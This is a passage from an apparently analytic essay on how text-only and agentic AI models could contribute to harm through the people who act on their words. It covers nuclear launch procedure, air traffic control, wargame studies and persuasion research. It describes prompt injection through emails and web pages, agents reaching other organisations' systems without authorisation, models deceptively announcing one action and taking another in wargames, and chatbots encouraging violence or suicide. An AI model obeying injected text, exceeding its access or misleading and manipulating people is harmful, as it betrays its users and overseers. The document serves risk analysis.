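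Tools also make it more dangerous for a model to read text from strangers. Schneier's 2024 essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares language models with the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices, so a caller could get free calls with a toy whistle from a cereal box. A language model likewise receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward other emails to an attacker, a model that can send email may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

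If a model follows malicious instructions in an email, the worst it can immediately do through a text-only interface is give the user a false or manipulative summary, which the user may not believe, whereas a model with access to the mailbox can forward the emails. OpenAI similarly warned that ChatGPT agent might come across hidden instructions on a web page and share a user's private data. Schneier thought that developers could block individual attacks but not the whole class, since models are useful because the text they read changes what they do. Removing the tools leaves this weakness in place, but a person then has to act before the malicious text can affect the mailbox.

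### How many people use agents?

OpenAI's own figures suggest that Codex, its programming agent, is growing rapidly. The company counted 1.6 million users in early March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). By June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). About a fifth of them were office and other knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. Roughly a million people who weren't programmers by trade were therefore using a programming agent, and they may be less able to judge the code it writes.

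OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a broader claim in October 2025. Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks* quotes him as saying, "Almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users." This shows that Codex is common inside the company that sells it, but not how much of the code Codex writes. An engineer who uses Codex for one function a week and writes everything else by hand is also a Codex user.

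All these numbers come from a company with a reason to report growth. They also count people rather than actions, so they can't show how often an agent changes anything important. They are still good enough to show that people use models with direct access outside the laboratory.

### When the user runs the code

A model without tools can still write a program that a person then runs. Suppose a technician at a water company asks a text-only chatbot for a script to delete old log files and runs it on a live server. The script has the wrong folder name and deletes the pump schedules.

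This is human-mediated access, as when the woman at the dam pasted in code she didn't understand. If the technician also pastes an error message back into the chat, he does by hand what software does in steps 3 and 5 of the primes.py example.

The pasted script can access more than a tool call could. On the live server, it runs with the technician's permissions, while in Anthropic's container it would have had no internet connection and no pump schedules to delete. A text-only interface keeps the model off the server, but it doesn't limit what the code can do once somebody has copied it there.

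The protection the person provides here depends on how well people review such code. The Codex figures don't measure how much of the code anyone read before running it. The primes.py repair was a single colon, which a user could check at a glance. Few people would check a 2,000-line program as carefully, especially if they asked for it because they couldn't write it themselves.

Anthropic's guide to the text editor recommends running tests after an edit, and includes a sample check that the edited program is valid Python. The technician's script would pass that check, because a command to delete the wrong folder is still valid code. A test on a copy of the server would probably have caught the mistake. Software can run such tests automatically after every edit, whereas someone pasting from a chat window has to remember to run them.

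Readers of Schneier's essay argued about a similar problem. One said that people trust their assistants but verify their work, and another replied that checking everything defeats the purpose of having an assistant. Schneier answered that people trust an assistant enough, in a given role, to be comfortable not verifying everything. He added that people have thousands of years of experience with human assistants' mistakes and very little with AI mistakes. A reviewer who has learned to spot a tired colleague's errors may not know where to look in a model's code. This is a plausible reason to expect weak review, but it isn't based on measurements.

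### The unauthorised access of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in which their agents had reached other organisations' systems without authorisation. The systems were real, so unauthorised actions by agents are not limited to staged simulations.

The cases are much weaker evidence about text-only systems. The agents had tools, and a model with only a chat window could not have taken the same steps unless people had carried them out. If anything, this supports the modest claim that removing direct access makes catastrophe less likely, since these agents relied on that access. Getting into a company's computers is also far short of a catastrophe, and is different from getting control of a missile or an aircraft.

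## What stands between a model's text and a missile launch or an aircraft's course?

In both nuclear forces and air traffic control, a person takes the last step, and public documents describe in general terms what that person needs before acting. Much also happens earlier, while people are still working out what is going on.

### Who can launch a US nuclear weapon?

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the National Security Council first put this rule in writing in 1948. No general, admiral or defence secretary has the same authority, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) heard at its first hearing on the subject since 1976. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares briefings for Congress, describes roughly what would happen in an attack:

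1. Warning systems detect something, and the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders.
2. They give the president their assessment of the attack and explain the options.
3. The president picks a prepared war plan from a book that a military aide carries. If there is time, he can ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, to prepare another.
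4. He proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he keeps with him.
5. He sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, which prepares the weapons for launch.

Two officers underground carry out the order to launch a missile from a silo. According to the National Park Service, a Cold War crew would have heard a coded message, checked that it was authentic, unlocked a small red safe and taken one key each. Officers quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* describe a similar arrangement for today's Minuteman III missiles. A code first enables the missile, a step one officer compares to cocking a gun, and then both crew members have to turn keys.

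A model with only a text interface can't take any of these steps, and it would struggle even to reach the crew. According to the Department of War, crew members can't bring phones or other outside electronics into the launch centre, which is 60 to 70 feet underground, and a typo on a form can delay their entry to the site for hours. The officer Smith describes, who asks a chatbot whether to launch, would have no device to ask it on and couldn't launch alone.

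### Who can refuse?

Military leaders can advise the president on a launch order, but neither they nor Congress can veto it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. Members of the military must obey legal orders from a competent authority. They could question whether an attack was necessary or proportionate under the laws of war, but the Congressional Research Service expects this to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

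The crews have even less freedom to question an order. The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. Officers who stopped to reconsider the president's reasons would be failing the "always" requirement.

The safeguards test whether a launch order is genuine but leave the president to judge whether it is wise. Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, draws a similar distinction between past reforms, which guarded against rogue commanders and mistakes in silos, and current proposals, which aim to prevent an unwise first strike. If a model's text gave the president or an adviser a false belief, the missiles could launch even if all the codes and keys worked as intended.

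### Where a false belief could start

Warning data comes from radars and satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the system for assessing an attack uses two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. A fault in one is therefore unlikely to appear in the other. But if staff used one language model to summarise both, it could put the same error into both summaries.

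A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the process as "designed for speed and decisiveness" rather than debate.

Analysts disagree about how dangerous prompt launch is. Critics argue that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that acting on one within 30 minutes would have started a nuclear war. Defenders answer that a president can always wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack.

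A president could also order nuclear use with no missiles on the way, since the United States has never ruled out striking first. That decision might take days, which would leave more time to catch a mistake. But staff would also have time to write assessments and compare options, the tasks for which a language model is most likely to be used.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and called off the alert within minutes.

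On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his superiors would have relied partly on his report to decide how to respond.

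The Americans could check their alarm against a second source at once, but Petrov had no confirmation from ground radar either way. He relied partly on judgement, and doubted that a real first strike would consist of five missiles.

A text-only model could interfere much more easily with the second kind of check. It can't make a radar station detect a missile, but it could give an officer a plausible reason why an enemy might begin an attack with five missiles. It might also have suggested, as a good adviser would, that sunlight on clouds had caused the alarm. Two alarms that ended safely can't show how often people would catch future false alarms, with or without a chatbot.

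### Current policy on human control

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have made some commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the commitments, whose wording varies a good deal.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress then made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The clause, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, also covers checking messages from command authorities.

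China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and keep weapons under human control. India made a similar statement about nuclear decisions in February 2026. At a May 2026 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decision. Russia's report to the conference promised that humans would have a decisive role.

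The American wording is broader than the joint statement with China, because "informing" covers the advice that comes before a decision. The broader wording may not change much in practice. The US military's 2012 definition of a human in the loop applies to weapons that need a person to select and authorise each target, and there is no agreed definition for advice. A staff officer who reads a model's assessment, finds it convincing and passes it up the chain of command is a human in the loop. As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers had no agreed limits on AI tools in nuclear operations and were not negotiating any.

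A bill drafted in the U.S. Senate in 2026 would treat any Defense Department use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as high-consequence, which could well include using it for advice. General Anthony Cotton, when he led STRATCOM, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Faster decisions could leave more time to check a warning, or they could eliminate the few minutes that officers used in 1979 to phone the radar stations.

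### Language models on military staffs

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists.

Axios reported that the US military used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, and that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Defense Department's GenAI.mil service brings Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT into military work. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, as wanting leading models on "every unclassified and classified network".

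These reports show that staff have access to the models, but not what Claude contributed to the raid or whether it changed a commander's decision. None of them describes a language model being used in the nuclear launch process. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of strategic advice in which officers at the US military's European Command could give a model data about Russian troop movements and ask it to suggest ways to deter an attack. This is a proposal rather than a known use, but it would need only a text interface.

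Officers who consult a model would bring their own errors to the conversation. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, when misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear-armed states close to catastrophe, and predicts that AI decision support will compound the problem. A model would compound it by elaborating on whatever an officer already suspects.

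### What models recommend in simulated crises

Researchers have studied what advice models would give, and the newest results disagree with some of the older ones. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three test games at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first, the players avoided war but made some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one country had new tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefield use, and the players avoided even the demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons heavily.

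League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals cause the escalation, rather than a disposition in the models. They ran each version only a few times and say that this can't settle the question. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which might explain the difference from earlier studies just as well.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used far more data and a much simpler task. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied them by naming different countries and adding sentences about the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force,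 or using nuclear force.

The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Averaged over the models, the rate of choosing a nuclear option was 31 per cent when the adviser served North Korea and 10 per cent when it served the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the models' explanations referred to them.

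The models were also inconsistent. Their five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. The Chinese model DeepSeek gave such mixed recommendations in 42 per cent of cases. An officer who asks only once would not see this inconsistency.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on some question. An officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of getting that advice. If he asks five times, the chance of getting it at least once is

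$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

Someone who already favours a threat could therefore keep asking until the model agreed and show his colleagues only that answer. But consistency wouldn't make the advice good. Google's Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

Jensen and colleagues didn't have human experts answer the same questions, so they can't say whether the models were more aggressive than people. The listed options also left out actions a real adviser might propose, such as asking for more information or sending a private message. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

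Touchent (2026) found a much more extreme result in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Nine models each advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a game over a scarce resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. According to the prompt, the model's leaders expected it to win. The prompt did not mention civilians. Touchent ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times. The table gives percentage launch rates for four of the models, first with the English prompt and then with the Japanese prompt.

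| Model | Alpha is losing badly | Sides are level | Alpha is winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

When Alpha was winning easily and would have won without launching, GPT-5.2 still launched in every English run, while Opus never did. In the same situation, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones.

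A further test on Sonnet, in the same winning position, suggests that a small change to the prompt can change the advice. Telling the model to write all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, but the rate was 37 per cent when the prompt, still in English, asked for the analysis in Japanese. An officer who asked for a thorough written analysis might not know that the request had affected the recommendation.

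The high launch rates deserve less weight. Touchent designed the task so that launching was the best move, and framed it as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that chose to launch may have been responding sensibly to the question it was given.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers over many turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The available actions included eight ways to make concessions or surrender, but no model chose any of them.

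Full strategic nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme move and the game replaced it with full nuclear war, under a rule that occasionally made a player's move more violent to imitate accidents. Deadlines also seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to escalate. It used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

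Press reports often say that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of these games. King's College London gives that figure for tactical use. Payne's paper also gives 95 per cent for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, and describes actual use as less common than signalling. Both figures can be right if at least one side used a tactical weapon in nearly every game. Neither figure measures how often models advise a human leader to use nuclear weapons, since no humans were playing.

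*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* summarises an older study in which five models ran eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. *Human vs. Machine* compared simulated responses from models with those of 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis game that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed.

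No two nuclear-armed states have fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, so nobody can check these simulations against a real one. Repeating the simulations doesn't help. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Their own models also sometimes seemed to reproduce history instead of reasoning about the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

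A bigger gap for text-only systems is that none of these experiments had a commander read the advice and decide what to do. Jaipersaud and Creager's work has the same limit. The findings about wording, language and repeated runs are probably more useful than the headline rates, because they suggest that a careful officer could get quite different advice for reasons she would never notice.

### How an aircraft changes course

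An air traffic controller can't steer an aircraft. She watches positions and altitudes on a radar display and speaks to pilots by radio. When she gives a clearance, such as permission to descend to a certain altitude, the pilot repeats it so that she can catch a misheard number. The pilots then fly the aircraft themselves or set the autopilot. On some routes controllers can also send clearances as text, which the crew accept or reject on a cockpit display.

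An air traffic controller herself has only human-mediated access to aircraft. Her whole job is to change where they go by sending words to people, so air traffic control is an odd example of something that words can't affect. A chatbot lacks the controller's authority and her place on the radio frequency, both of which make pilots inclined to do what she says.

Pilots can refuse a controller's instruction. US rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and allow pilots to deviate from a clearance in an emergency or in response to a collision warning. These warnings come from TCAS, an onboard system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and doesn't depend on the controller. It first alerts the crew to traffic, then issues an instruction to climb or descend if the danger grows. When both aircraft have TCAS, it coordinates the instructions so that the aircraft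 are directed in opposite vertical directions.

A model's text could affect an aircraft's course if a controller or pilot consulted the model about traffic, weather or a fault. Wrong advice would then have to get past the readback, the other pilot's judgement and the collision warning. The readback would do little to catch a mistake the controller already believed, because it confirms only that the pilot heard her instruction correctly.

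### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were at the same altitude and on course to collide over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance work had disabled part of his automatic warning system and his main phone lines, so colleagues in Germany who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

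The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

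The automated instruction was correct, and the Tupolev would probably have been safe if its crew had followed it. The controller's instruction would have been reasonable if TCAS had not existed, and his screen didn't show what TCAS had advised. The German investigators also criticised the rules of the time, which didn't make clear enough which instruction a pilot should follow. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

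The accident counts against the idea that having a person in the path always makes a system safer. It also shows that words alone can contribute directly to many deaths. But it doesn't follow that pilots should defer to language models. TCAS measures a few quantities, issues only a handful of different instructions and coordinates with the other aircraft, and engineers can test it against very large numbers of simulated encounters. A chatbot in the cockpit might also contradict the controller, but pilots would have none of those reasons to believe it.

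### AI in aviation and industrial control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, because inspectors can test the first kind once and expect it to stay the same. The FAA also advised against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to remain with people.

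In 2025 the agency said it was using machine learning and language modelling to search incident reports for signs of danger. This use is far removed from radio instructions to pilots, but officials who read the results can change flight routes or procedures for every aircraft in an area. Unlike a controller with two aircraft converging, they have weeks to check the original reports.

Operators of power stations and other plants have begun to use similar tools. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, uses an AI system to search its huge collection of technical documents. The system doesn't run the reactor, but it could give a technician the wrong version of a procedure, and the technician could follow it.

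In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advised that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They also asked operators to keep a person responsible, and to prefer sending data out to an AI system over letting the system into the control network.

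The agencies' advice would rule out letting software open the spillway gate on the model's instruction. It would allow the woman on duty to ask a model about the reservoir, provided that she made the decision. The agencies' advice is therefore strongest on direct access. When she makes the decision, its protection depends on whether she can tell good answers from bad ones, and on how often people in her position just do what the model tells them.

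### The judgements that text could distort

For each system, some steps are out of reach of a model that can only write to a person, and some judgements are not.

| System | What the model can't do itself | What its text could distort |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear forces | Authenticate as the president, send a valid order, turn a launch key | Whether a warning seems real, what an enemy seems to intend, which options staff put forward |
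| Air traffic | Give a clearance, move the flight controls, change a TCAS instruction | How a controller plans her traffic, what a pilot thinks a fault or a rule means |
| Industrial plant | Operate equipment | What a technician thinks a gauge or a manual means |

The middle column is reassuring about a model acting by itself, and it supports Smith's view that nobody would wire a weapon to a chatbot. It offers little reassurance about the right-hand column, where protection varies greatly between systems. If a controller makes a bad decision, the pilots can object, and TCAS, which doesn't depend on the controller's beliefs, may still separate the aircraft. A technician's mistake may trigger an automatic shutdown. A president who has come to believe that an attack is under way can still give a valid order even if everyone in the conference objects.

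The president also has the most advisers and the best sensors, and a chatbot's text would have to get past many sceptical people to reach him.

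## How often do people act on what a model tells them?

In the worked example with invented numbers, a reader carries out a harmful instruction one time in 100. Researchers have measured how often people go along with a model in several settings, and most of the rates are far higher. But the researchers asked people for small things, such as changing their opinion on a government policy or their answer to a puzzle, and people may do those more readily than they would open a spillway gate.

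### Changed opinions

The largest body of evidence on opinions comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Oxford University, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several other institutions. In their experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across the different versions of the experiment, they moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group.

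A shift of that size changes what someone does only if they were already close to acting. Suppose the woman at the dam will open a gate once she is 90 per cent sure that she should. She will open it and flood the campsite if a chatbot moves her from 85 to 94 per cent, but not if it moves her from 20 to 29.

Much of the persuasive power came from the training that developers give a model after it has learned to write. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different training of this kind differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers estimated that ten times more computing power would add only 1.6. They also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the best score. A persuasive model needn't come from a large company, since this method raised Llama 3.1 8B,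 a small, openly published model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o.

The prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. The most effective of eight prompts, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point. Prompts that produced more factual claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

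About a fifth of those claims were inaccurate. An AI system with web search rated 466,769 of them, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

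The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason they persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more money the more they persuaded. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

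| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, as whether they felt a persuader had lied to them had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

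When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading limits some harms more than others. A plan that needs somebody's help for a year would take many conversations, but an operator has to be persuaded only for the minute it takes to open a gate.

In both studies, the researchers told the models to persuade. The results therefore show what a model can do when instructed, but are little evidence of how often one would try without being told to. The participants were also paid volunteers with almost nothing at stake, and no colleague, procedure or gauge contradicted what they read.

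### Costly actions

The last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, which cost people money, unlike agreeing with something in a survey. They gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had collected money for the same charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on new donations.

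The money was real, but it was at most a pound, and most people already think well of children's charities. The experiment shows that a model's text can change what people do, at least when they have little reason to refuse.

Users campaigning to keep GPT-4o pressured OpenAI's staff, who could operate the system. The staff restored the model for paying customers within days of removing it in August 2025, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

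Most real conversations involve no attempt to persuade anybody. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using language models to sort the transcripts and protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations in which a user might come to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the model, or let it make decisions that should depend on the user's own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

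In some of those conversations, users called the model "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Other users had it write every message to a romantic interest, apparently sent the messages as written, and came straight back for the next one.

About one in 5,600 conversations (0.018 per cent) contained signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the model had drafted. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce 18,000 such cases. The true figure may well be higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm, so a company would not have spotted the problem from its approval ratings.

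The study has a larger gap for critical systems, because Sharma and colleagues screened out purely technical conversations. Most of the deference they found concerned matters such as relationships and health. An engineer who followed a wrong instruction about a pump would probably not appear in the figures. Two of the four researchers listed Anthropic as their employer. The study's check on its automatic sorting was fairly lenient, since it counted a rating as a match if it was within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

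### Cases that reached the courts

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. He told it about his plan, and it encouraged him. He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and to two other charges, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, beginning with treatment in a psychiatric hospital.

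The court had the messages, so there is no doubt that the chatbot encouraged Chail, but it is much less clear whether he would have gone to Windsor without that encouragement. He was mentally ill and wanted revenge for the massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919. He had also applied for jobs that might bring him near the royal family before he created the companion. The judge had to sentence Chail and did not have to decide what he would have done without the chatbot. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can contribute to a violent plan but poor evidence that it can cause one. The police also stopped him before he hurt anybody.

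In recent American lawsuits, the claim that a chatbot contributed to harm is mostly unproven. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful relationship. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving undecided whether the chatbots contributed to his death.

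The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. In December 2025 the estate of a woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusions about her. Families in such cases generally don't have to show that the chatbot was the only cause. American courts often ask whether a company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so a court could find the company liable even if illness, isolation or other causes also contributed.

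The people in these cases were distressed or deluded, and their conversations often went on for weeks or months, so the cases are weak evidence of how an operator on duty would respond to a model. They also can't show how often people act on what a chatbot tells them, because people who ignored a chatbot's encouragement have no reason to sue.

### Following wrong advice

A reader can follow a model's mistaken advice simply by failing to notice the error, without being persuaded of anything unusual. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with seven short puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

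Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with the chatbot consulted it on roughly half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

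This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people fall for the obvious answer even without a chatbot. Participants with no chatbot solved only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 31.5 per cent of those for which it had the wrong answer, including the ones they never asked about. The bad advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 14 per 100 puzzles, far less than 80. On the puzzles for which the chatbot had the right answer, the success rate rose to 71 per cent.

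People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people without it), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. An operator who feels surer after asking a chatbot may be less likely to ring a colleague.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as people with no deadline did, but rejecting the advice helped them less. When Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments, people under time pressure who had received a wrong answer found the right one only 6 per cent of the time. They rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one more than twice as often.

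In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They followed wrong advice 58 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people without the money or the feedback. Operators of critical systems have far stronger reasons to be right than these participants did, but they don't always get immediate feedback. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback.

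Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied only the feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it could argue for either answer, and the researchers recorded whether it persuaded the participant.

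| The model's first four answers | Participants learned the correct answers | Participants did not learn them |
|---|---|---|
| All right | persuaded 67% | persuaded 38% |
| All wrong | persuaded 21% | persuaded 48% |

Participants relied on the model heavily from the beginning, and only evidence of its mistakes reduced their reliance. Without feedback, they did not become more sceptical even after four conversations with a model that was wrong about everything. In another experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers.

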